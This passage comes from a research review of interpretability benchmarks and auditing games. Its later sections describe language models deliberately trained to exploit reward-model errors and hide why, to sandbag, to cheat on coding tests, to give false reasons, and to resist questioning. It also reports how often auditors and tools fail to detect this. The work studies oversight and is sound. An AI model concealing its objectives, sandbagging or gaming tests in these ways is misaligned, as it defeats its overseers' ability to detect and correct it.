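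On CMD, many methods are now close to perfect on the easier tasks. On the Mary task with GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75, EAP and both versions of EAP-IG score 0.03, and the best competition entries score 0.02. Results are less consistent on harder tasks. On the harder science questions with Llama, EAP scores 0.18 and the two versions of EAP-IG score 0.22 and 0.37. One competition entry, which removes connections with unstable effects, has some of the best scores on the Mary task but scores 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama, where plain EAP scores 0.09.

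A method can have a nearly perfect CMD and still have serious faults. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that both metrics weight circuits with 1 to 2% of the components the same as those with 50 to 51%, by which point almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour. If all circuits below 2% of the model failed completely and all larger ones were perfect, CMD would be only about 0.02, even though the small circuits are the ones a person might be able to understand.

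Results from the network with a known circuit also call for caution, because they suggest that the most faithful circuits aren't always the most accurate. On this network, the benchmark can test whether a method ranks the true connections highest, as Gupta and colleagues did. A version of EAP that uses mean ablation scores 0.78 on this test, compared with 0.71 for one version of EAP-IG. On CMD, where lower is better, the order reverses for the Mary task in GPT-2 small, with 0.29 for mean-ablation EAP and 0.03 for EAP-IG. This may be partly because CMD is measured with counterfactual ablation, which favors methods that use the same kind, and one small network can't settle the matter.

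### MIB's causal-variable track

In the other track, the benchmark supplies a simple algorithm for each task, and a method has to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. If the correct answer to a colour question is the fourth option, "D", one variable is the position of that option and another is the letter to output. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts.

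The table shows Arad and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations. The next three methods learn which units to swap, but they choose from different units. For plain neurons, the units are the individual numbers in the activations.

| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Continent | Country | Language | Carrying a one |
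|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94 | 77 | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Plain neurons | 86 | 66 | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 80 | 58 | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Principal components | 65 | 53 | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 |
| Swap the whole activation | 77 | 46 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search had the highest average of these five methods in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and variable, all except the carry variable in Gemma. Sparse autoencoder features had a lower average than plain neurons in all 12 combinations where Arad and colleagues report both. At the best single layer, the gap is often smaller, and the autoencoder features scored one point higher than neurons in three cases. Mueller and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as high-variance, sometimes close to the best methods and sometimes close to the worst.

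Distributed alignment search beat sparse autoencoders, but it had an advantage. It trains directly on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without any information about the task. Comparing sparse autoencoders with plain neurons is fairer, because the same procedure selects the units in both cases. If the autoencoders' features had matched the concepts that the model uses, selecting from them should have worked better than selecting from neurons.

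Only one team entered this track of Arad and colleagues' competition. The team extended distributed alignment search with non-linear functions and raised Llama's scores on RAVEL from 75, 58 and 63 to about 84, 70 and 72. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a search with enough flexibility can find variables that the model doesn't have. Arad and colleagues cite that result and say that more controls are needed to show that the method isn't learning the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model. Until someone runs such controls, the higher scores are weak evidence of progress.

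A different weakness is that the benchmark can't distinguish a poor method from a wrong account of the model, because its algorithms are only hypotheses about how the models work. In the column for carrying a one, distributed alignment search gets 65% at its best layer in Llama, and the competition's extension does no better. Either the methods aren't good enough to find the carry variable or Llama doesn't add in this way. Sutter, Yao and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, favour the second explanation.

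The mix of test pairs also affects the score. *PLOT* (2026) criticises MIB and earlier work for combining pairs in which the swap should change the variable with pairs in which it shouldn't. If the swap should leave the variable unchanged in 70% of the pairs, a method that found and changed nothing could score 70%. *PLOT* instead reports the two kinds of pairs separately, which would be an easy improvement to MIB.

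### When a part beats the whole

Distributed alignment search outperformed swapping the whole activation throughout the table. Some of this gain is legitimate, because swapping the whole activation also transfers attributes that should stay the same on RAVEL. But a learned direction can also outperform the whole activation for a less legitimate reason, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines.

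Suppose the logit difference is $h_1-h_2$, and the source input raises $h_1$ by 2 and $h_2$ by 1. Copying the whole activation raises the logit difference by 1. Copying only $h_1$ raises it by 2. The part has twice the effect of the whole because it leaves out $h_2$, which pulls the other way. In general, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, $w$ the gradient of the logit difference, and $d_1,\dots,d_n$ a full set of directions at right angles to one another. Then, approximately,

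$$w^{\top}\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^{\top}d_i)(d_i^{\top}\Delta),$$

so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect only if the others together have a negative one. Isolating a concept more cleanly isn't required.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested distributed alignment search in the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the direction it found had three times that effect. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 times. The usual training objective rewards larger changes, so it selects directions that exaggerate the effect. Changing only the objective, to match the effect of copying the whole activation, removed most of the excess. Earlier in the network, the method sometimes indicated an effect at places where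 copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

They argue that this explains why the method's median score is two to three times that of whole-activation patching on CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of linguistic tasks. The problem affects MIB less, because MIB counts only whether the output is the expected one, not how far the logits move. However, an exaggerated intervention can still change the output to the expected one. Researchers should therefore report the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training and takes little compute.

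### MIB in late 2026

Papers from October and November 2026 still use MIB's tasks, and Arad and colleagues said that its leaderboard would stay open. But many newer results don't come from the private test set, so they don't form a single ranking.

In the causal-variable track, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations as a set of regions, each with its own few directions, and learns both the regions and the directions without labels. Its method beat sparse autoencoders and other unsupervised methods on RAVEL and the colour questions, and was often competitive with supervised ones. The comparison used MIB's validation data and took the other methods' scores from the MIB paper. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that MIB's scores come from single training runs, and does the same for its own scores. When it repeated one experiment three times, the results varied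 by only 0.9 points, but that experiment covered only one site in one model. The private test set for the colour questions has just 50 questions, so gaps of a few points there may not mean much.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used MIB's circuit track to test a replacement for the gradient step in the track's best baselines. Vaidyanathan and colleagues questioned what the track measures. Because faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is necessary for a task or specific to it, they measured how much performance the model lost without the circuit and subtracted the average damage to other tasks. They also gave small circuits more weight.

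Their own method, JuntaLearner, searches for sets of components that matter together, which helps when some components act as backups for others. In GPT-2 small, patching the Name Mover Heads alone had an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for the backup heads, which makes the backups look more important. When the researchers stopped other components from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups. On MIB's public test data, JuntaLearner beat the circuits from Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method, on CMD and both new measures. The researchers don't report a win on CPR.

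### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

Researchers long judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few features they use. SAEBench, from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), added tests closer to what people want from autoencoders. Its eight evaluations include RAVEL and tests of whether a feature's label predicts when it is active, whether a few features are enough to classify texts, and whether editing features can remove one concept or body of knowledge without harming others. For most of these tests, the ground truth is a set of human labels or the behaviour of the edited model.

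*SAEBench* compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on its other tests. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. It did slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating concepts, which is a good argument for testing several things at once. But *MIB* notes that some existing benchmarks compare only methods of the same class, so the best autoencoder could still be worse than a much simpler tool.

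AxBench (Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using hundreds of concepts. In the detection task, a method must tell which texts contain a concept. In the steering task, it must make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that contains the concept but is unreadable gets 0.

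Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, some of the best results came from subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task, though their steering results depend partly on how the researcher chooses the feature. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed that selecting features by their effect on the output, rather than by the texts that activate them, made steering two to three times as effective and brought it close to supervised methods.

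Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to look for conditions in which sparse autoencoders might help with classification. They made the task harder by providing few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Probes on autoencoder features sometimes outperformed ordinary probes on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary probes, and choosing the best probe for each dataset, gave no consistent improvement. The researchers could also use the autoencoders to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but simpler methods found these too.

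These results favour a simple probe when a company or auditor already knows which concept to look for. They are weaker evidence about exploration, because all these tests start from a named concept, whereas a dictionary learned without labels should be most useful for finding something nobody thought to look for. AxBench's steering ranking is also little evidence of whether an explanation is right, since a prompt can control a model very well without revealing anything about its internals.

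### Would an untrained network score as well?

A benchmark score for a sparse autoencoder should depend on what the language model has learned. The tests described earlier, with randomised language models and partly random autoencoders, suggest that scores for feature labels often don't depend on this. Other common scores have the same problem. Heap and colleagues found that reconstruction measures were also similar for trained and randomised language models in many settings. When classifying texts with a few features, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored 0.69, close to the 0.72 of fully trained ones.

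SAEBench collects these same kinds of score. The near-tie on classification probably arises because a large dictionary contains thousands of directions, and the researcher uses labelled examples to pick those that best separate the texts. Among so many directions, a few are likely to work reasonably well by chance, and selecting them accounts for much of the classification score.

Neither test shows that sparse autoencoders learn nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are, since this did differ between trained and randomised models. They also recommend routinely reporting a randomised baseline. Only the gap between a score and its baseline is evidence that training helped. MIB's circuit track already publishes the scores of random circuits, a similar baseline that makes its results easier to interpret.

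The table compares the main benchmarks. No model in it has more than 9 billion parameters, so all of them are far smaller than the models an auditor would most want to check.

| Benchmark | What counts as truth | Methods covered | Largest model tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | The program that the researchers compiled | Any method that makes claims about mechanism | Tiny compiled transformers | Weights are mostly zero and features don't share dimensions |
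| InterpBench | The circuit that the researchers trained into the network | Circuit discovery | A transformer with 6 layers of 4 heads | One task per network, and training may distort gradients |
| FIND | The function that the researchers wrote or built | Automated descriptions | None (the tool studies separate functions) | Doesn't test components inside a working model |
| RAVEL | The correct output after a swap of one attribute | Feature and subspace methods | Llama 3.1 8B (as part of MIB) | The model may not store the attributes separately |
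| MIB, circuits | The full model's behaviour | Circuit discovery | Llama 3.1 8B | Faithful circuits may be wrong, and small ones count for little |
| MIB, causal variables | The output that a proposed algorithm predicts | Feature and subspace methods | Llama 3.1 8B | The algorithm may be wrong, and flexible methods can learn the variable themselves |
| SAEBench | Human labels and the effects of edits | Sparse autoencoders | Gemma 2 2B (main comparison) | Partly random dictionaries come close on several of the same kinds of score |
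| AxBench | Concept labels and a language model's ratings | Steering and detection, including prompts and probes | Gemma 2 9B | Success doesn't require a correct explanation |

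## Do interpretability tools help an auditor find a hidden behaviour?

Interpretability tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviours in a few experiments, but better ways of questioning the model have usually helped more. The evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour and conceal it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. A tool's uplift is the auditors' success rate with the tool minus their success rate without it, in percentage points.

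Unlike the benchmarks in the previous section, these games don't require researchers to know the model's true mechanism. The researchers planted the behaviour, so they can check whether the auditor found it. But the games provide little evidence about whether a tool's account of the model's internals is correct, because an auditor can succeed with a wrong account that happens to prompt the right question.

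### The model that put chocolate in omelettes

The best-known game used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to please reward models. A reward model grades another model's answers during training and is supposed to imitate human judgement. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why it did so. Claude also exploited errors outside those 47, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

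Four teams with different levels of access to the model and its training data investigated the model without knowing any of this. After an open-ended phase, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that succeeded could all study a sample of the training data, while the fourth team had no such access and failed.

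Some of the teams' questioning came close to the answer. When auditors started the model's reply with words about what it should remember not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. But the decisive step was finding the small set of training documents about reward models' errors. A team could then read the full list of errors in those documents or ask the model for it.

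The best-performing team found these documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the features that became active. For each feature, the researcher looked at the training texts that activated it most, until one feature led to the documents.

Anthropic then used the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning, and found the documents equally well. The autoencoder had a real advantage only when the search started from the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for that recipe returns only other recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes it include some for reward models' errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they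 caused the model to add the chocolate. Auditors often start from odd behaviour, so this comparison is more relevant to them, but it is a demonstration and doesn't give a success rate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams.

An AI agent can play the same game many times because it starts afresh each time, whereas human auditors know the answer after playing once. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the game to an AI investigator with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability, and it won 13% of the time. In single runs, the investigator tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that semantic search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so it may win less often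 on unfamiliar models. Repeated runs on one target model also can't show which tools work in general.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

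The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained transcript models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained document models on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had the behaviour. During the audits, every model played the part of PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that document models initially admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models to conceal it, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a model to imitate conversations with the admissions removed. KTO also used the original admissions as examples of what not to write, and models trained this way concealed the behaviour better. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing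 them gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. In each configuration, the researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 runs.

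Three of the extra tools were unusual ways of prompting the target. Prefilling makes the target begin its answer with words the investigator chooses. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text without the chat format. Each tool also had a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs and the investigator received all the results.

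| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion, the best tool, scored 58.0% overall but did much better on document models than on transcript models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document models with SFT concealment and 82.6% on those with KTO. Half of the targets are transcript models, so its average on those must have been only about 31%. Document models learned their behaviour from raw text, so having them continue raw text may lead them to reproduce what they read. The highest score in the benchmark is therefore probably due in large part to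 how the researchers planted the behaviour.

The five white-box tools were honesty steering, a second kind of steering based on prefills that draw out admissions, a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles, and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into predicted words.

White-box tools helped with the easiest targets, which were document models with SFT concealment. The five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on transcript models with SFT concealment. With KTO concealment, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models.

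Over the whole benchmark, these gains and losses roughly cancel out. But honesty steering accounts for much of the losses, and the other four tools average about 3 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering were the strongest, while the autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group of models.

No tool helped much with the hardest targets, the transcript models with KTO concealment. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

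The scoring is also lenient, since a list of nine false claims and one correct one counts as a success. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often auditors miss a hidden behaviour but not how often they would report one in a harmless model.

The benchmark had to be repaired because about 11% of the KTO training examples wrongly contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer, and some models learned to invent user replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found the fault when they checked the investigators' transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. They retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the version published in March 2026, before the repair, chat alone had scored about 37%. The main pattern held after the repair, but the fault shows that the people who build a model organism may not know everything it does.

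### Good evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the investigator little or no help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Investigators often neglect or misuse their tools. Those given text completion without scaffolding did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in document models, but investigators with the plain version found those behaviours only about 15% of the time. Investigators with prefilling often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

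Noisy output can also distract investigators. Models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and investigators followed these leads. Petri's conversations had a similar effect on detection of a strong concern for animal welfare, which fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37, although they raised detection of deferring to users who are wrong from 17 runs to 41. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

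Finally, an investigator can see useful evidence and still miss the hidden behaviour. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Investigators also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but investigators mistook this for flattery.

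A developer who shows that a tool's output contains the right clue hasn't shown that an auditor would find the hidden behaviour. For the same reason, a poor result could be the fault of either the tool or the way the investigator used it.

### Would questioning alone have found it?

Uplift also depends on what the tool is compared with. One of AuditBench's behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation. In document models with SFT concealment, chat alone found it in 1 of 16 runs, and the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. Activation oracles found it in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each found it in 15. An auditor could therefore find the behaviour from the model's outputs without reading its activations, but chat alone was a poor way to draw it out.

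A white-box tool may get credit for information that the auditor could have obtained by questioning the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. Evidence from other model organisms suggests that it matters a great deal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found that black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that readily stated their bias (a correlation of 0.79). Two researchers could therefore get different results for the same tool if one happened to train models that state their biases more readily.

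Zhong and colleagues controlled for this by training 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to follow known rules. Each model answers yes or no in one of three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. The input lists ten fields, and the rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might violate the policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

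The researchers then varied what the models learned to write about their decisions. One third of the models learned to give the true reason, and another third learned only to answer yes or no. The rest learned to give a confident but false reason based on fields that have no role in the rule, such as the user's trust score. Questioning should therefore work well on the truthful models and mislead an auditor about those that give false reasons.

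The paper also proves a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the questions and answers that the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The auditor has to predict the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. Call the accuracy of the best possible predictor $A_{\text{without}}$ if it lacks the tool's output and $A_{\text{with}}$ if it has that output too. The paper's result is that

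$$A_{\text{without}} \;\le\; A_{\text{with}} \;\le\; A_{\text{without}} + \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

$I$ measures, in nats, how much information the tool's output adds about $Y$ for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. For scale, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, the best possible accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.10$, or 10 percentage points. If the tool adds no information, the best possible accuracy can't rise.

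The limit holds because seeing the tool's output changes the best estimate of the probability of a "yes" from $p$ to $p'$. On average, accuracy can't improve by more than the average size of $p'-p$, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that average to the square root of half the information.

The limit applies only to ideal predictors. A real auditor who makes poor use of the questions and answers could benefit from a tool that just presents the same information more clearly. So a gain in an experiment doesn't by itself prove that the tool revealed something new inside the model.

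In the experiment, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the target's answers, plus the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The gradient tool calculates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each field changed slightly. Relevance patching, or RelP, is a related way of scoring the fields. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

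| What the auditor had besides ten answers | Model gives no reason | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation (black-box) | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

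When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them was the best method. The two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points when the models gave no reasons, and about 3 to 4 when the reasons were false. The other white-box tools gave no reliable gain in any column, even though the rule used at most four labelled fields.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what each method's scores for the fields depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for plain gradients, and at most 2.3% for the other methods. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field it was scoring, whether or not that field affected the decision. The other methods detected information that was present in the model, while the gradient methods came closer to detecting information that the model used.

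The accuracy figures understate how well gradients found the right fields. When models gave no reasons, the score out of 100 for naming the correct fields rose from 61.6 without a tool to 78.4 with RelP. But the auditor also has to work out thresholds and how the fields combine. For rules with four fields, RelP raised the score for naming fields by 22.7 points and accuracy by only 3.6.

The accuracy gain looks less impressive next to a simple search program that used only the ten answers but knew that the rule was a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no checks). The program scored 77.1% when models gave no reasons, about the same as gradients, and 78.5% when they gave false ones, about the same as RelP. A real auditor wouldn't know the form of the rule, but the result shows that GPT-5.1 could have got more out of the ten answers without access to the model's internals.

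Interpretability tools also give less of an advantage when an auditor can easily collect more answers from the model. With only three answers, RelP was about 10 points ahead of using no tool on the models that gave no reasons or false reasons, and the gap narrowed as the number of answers grew. Gradient methods may therefore be most useful for behaviours that an auditor can rarely trigger.

### Were the tests fair to white-box tools?

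AuditBench put its white-box tools at a disadvantage that the paper doesn't stress. Its autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools always return results for the same 50 general prompts, while the scaffolded black-box tools let the investigator give a hint about what to look for. An investigator who suspects a bias about AI policy can therefore ask 100 questions about that topic but can't check which features are active when the target discusses it. By contrast, the researcher who found the crucial documents in 90 minutes could choose the prompt.

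The benchmark favoured white-box tools in another way, because the concealment training taught the targets to resist questioning but not to hide anything from a tool that reads activations. A commenter on the forum post announcing *AuditBench* was surprised that white-box tools still mostly failed to win, and considered the result a meaningful setback for this use of interpretability. Another commenter agreed but thought it was mainly evidence against today's methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals. That is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to use today's methods.

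A stronger investigator might also do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. It would probably use its tools more often and follow fewer false leads. But it would also be better at questioning, so white-box tools might not give it any more uplift. Results with stronger models have still been disappointing. Pando used GPT-5.1 as its rule-writer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different task, predicting how changes to a prompt would alter behaviours that nobody had planted. It found no uplift from three activation-reading tools.

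Both teams also checked whether the tools' output was badly presented. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent run 78 experiments over about 25 hours, for around $600. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including new uses of autoencoder features and attention weights, and its best investigator beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error. Better presentation may still help in open-ended audits, where the investigator has to think of the hypothesis, but poor presentation is unlikely to fully explain the results.

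The effect of the targets' size is harder to judge. Pando's models have 2 billion parameters and AuditBench's have 70 billion, and neither group is close to the frontier. A more capable model might conceal its behaviour better, or its activations might contain clearer information about that behaviour.

### Tools that put hidden behaviour into words

Some newer tools that produce plain descriptions have done better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model derived from the same original and ask about its behaviour. The adapter is a white-box tool because it changes the model's weights, but it makes the model easier to question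 and doesn't reveal a mechanism.

On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The 53% and 44% figures don't match AuditBench's corrected results, in which the best black-box tool scores 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than it appears. *WaXup* (2026) has since tested a newer training method on smaller versions of AuditBench's models. It grades the models' descriptions directly, without an investigator, so its results can't be compared with these success rates.

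There is some evidence that adapters work better on larger models. In tests on new behaviours similar to those in training, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried adapters on two models from an earlier game. These models deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the models' answers described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that had no such behaviour. A single answer of this kind should therefore only about double an auditor's odds that a model is sandbagging. The rate across many answers is more informative, provided the auditor knows the normal rate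 for similar models.

The adapter was less successful at finding an underlying motive. On a copy of the model that sought high scores from reward models, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but the model's output never mentioned that motive.

Natural language autoencoders have come closer to finding that motive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If $h$ is the original activation and $z$ the description, training reduces the average of

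$$\lVert h-\mathrm{Rebuild}(z)\rVert^2.$$

Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, which helps when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. But a description can help to rebuild the activation and still contain false statements. For example, the researchers found that when a text is about a dynasty, a description might name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. They therefore look for themes that recur in the descriptions across neighbouring words and check those themes by other methods.

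Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new attempt at the reward-model game in which the AI investigator couldn't see the training data. The investigator found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is among the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal something that questioning doesn't. But the investigator still usually failed, and the result comes from one target model and from the company that developed the tool.

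*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the method to combine activations from several layers and positions and to make fewer false claims. These changes improved results on auditing tasks such as revealing knowledge that a model doesn't state and catching a fabrication. Results on every test improved early in training, but training for a long time made the tool worse at some of the auditing tasks. Developers therefore need to test these tools on auditing tasks throughout training, because a tool can keep getting better at rebuilding activations while becoming less useful to an auditor.

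## Do results on planted behaviours hold for naturally trained models?

Nobody has shown that results on planted behaviours hold for naturally trained models, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give good reasons for doubt. Auditing games are useful to an auditor only if a tool that finds planted behaviours also finds ones that arose in ordinary training. Developers already rely on this assumption to some extent. For example, Anthropic reports that methods from its game with the Claude model trained to please reward models informed later audits of production models.

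Results on planted behaviours could fail to hold for naturally trained models in two ways. Planting a behaviour might leave marks that ordinary training doesn't, which would make interpretability tools look better than they are. It might also damage the model in ways that make the tools look worse than they are. There is some evidence of both.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, further training a finished model on data about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this often leaves a trace of the subject in the model's activations, even when the model is reading unrelated text.

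They ran each model organism and the original model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and compared activations in the middle layer. For the token at position $j$, the average difference is

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big).$$

The researchers looked at the first five positions and interpreted the differences with Patchscopes, steering and the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into predicted words. One model had been trained on risky financial advice. When they steered it with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it talked about high-growth stocks. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

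An AI investigator then tried to work out what 33 model organisms had learned. With these results and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. With the results alone, it identified the subject for 82%, and with 50 questions but no results, for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along the trace with its value in the original model. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models and better on ordinary text in two of them, as you would expect from overfitting.

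Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A tool that relies on such traces may therefore miss an unwanted behaviour that a model learned during broad training.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. When half the data was unrelated text, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training, though one model also learned the planted facts less well. This may partly explain why white-box tools helped so little in auditing AuditBench's transcript models, whose training data was half ordinary conversation. But those models differ from the document models in other ways, and later work found that the effects of mixing are less predictable.

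### The same quirk from seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours in several ways to see how much the training recipe matters. They used two small models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The three behaviours were harmless: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

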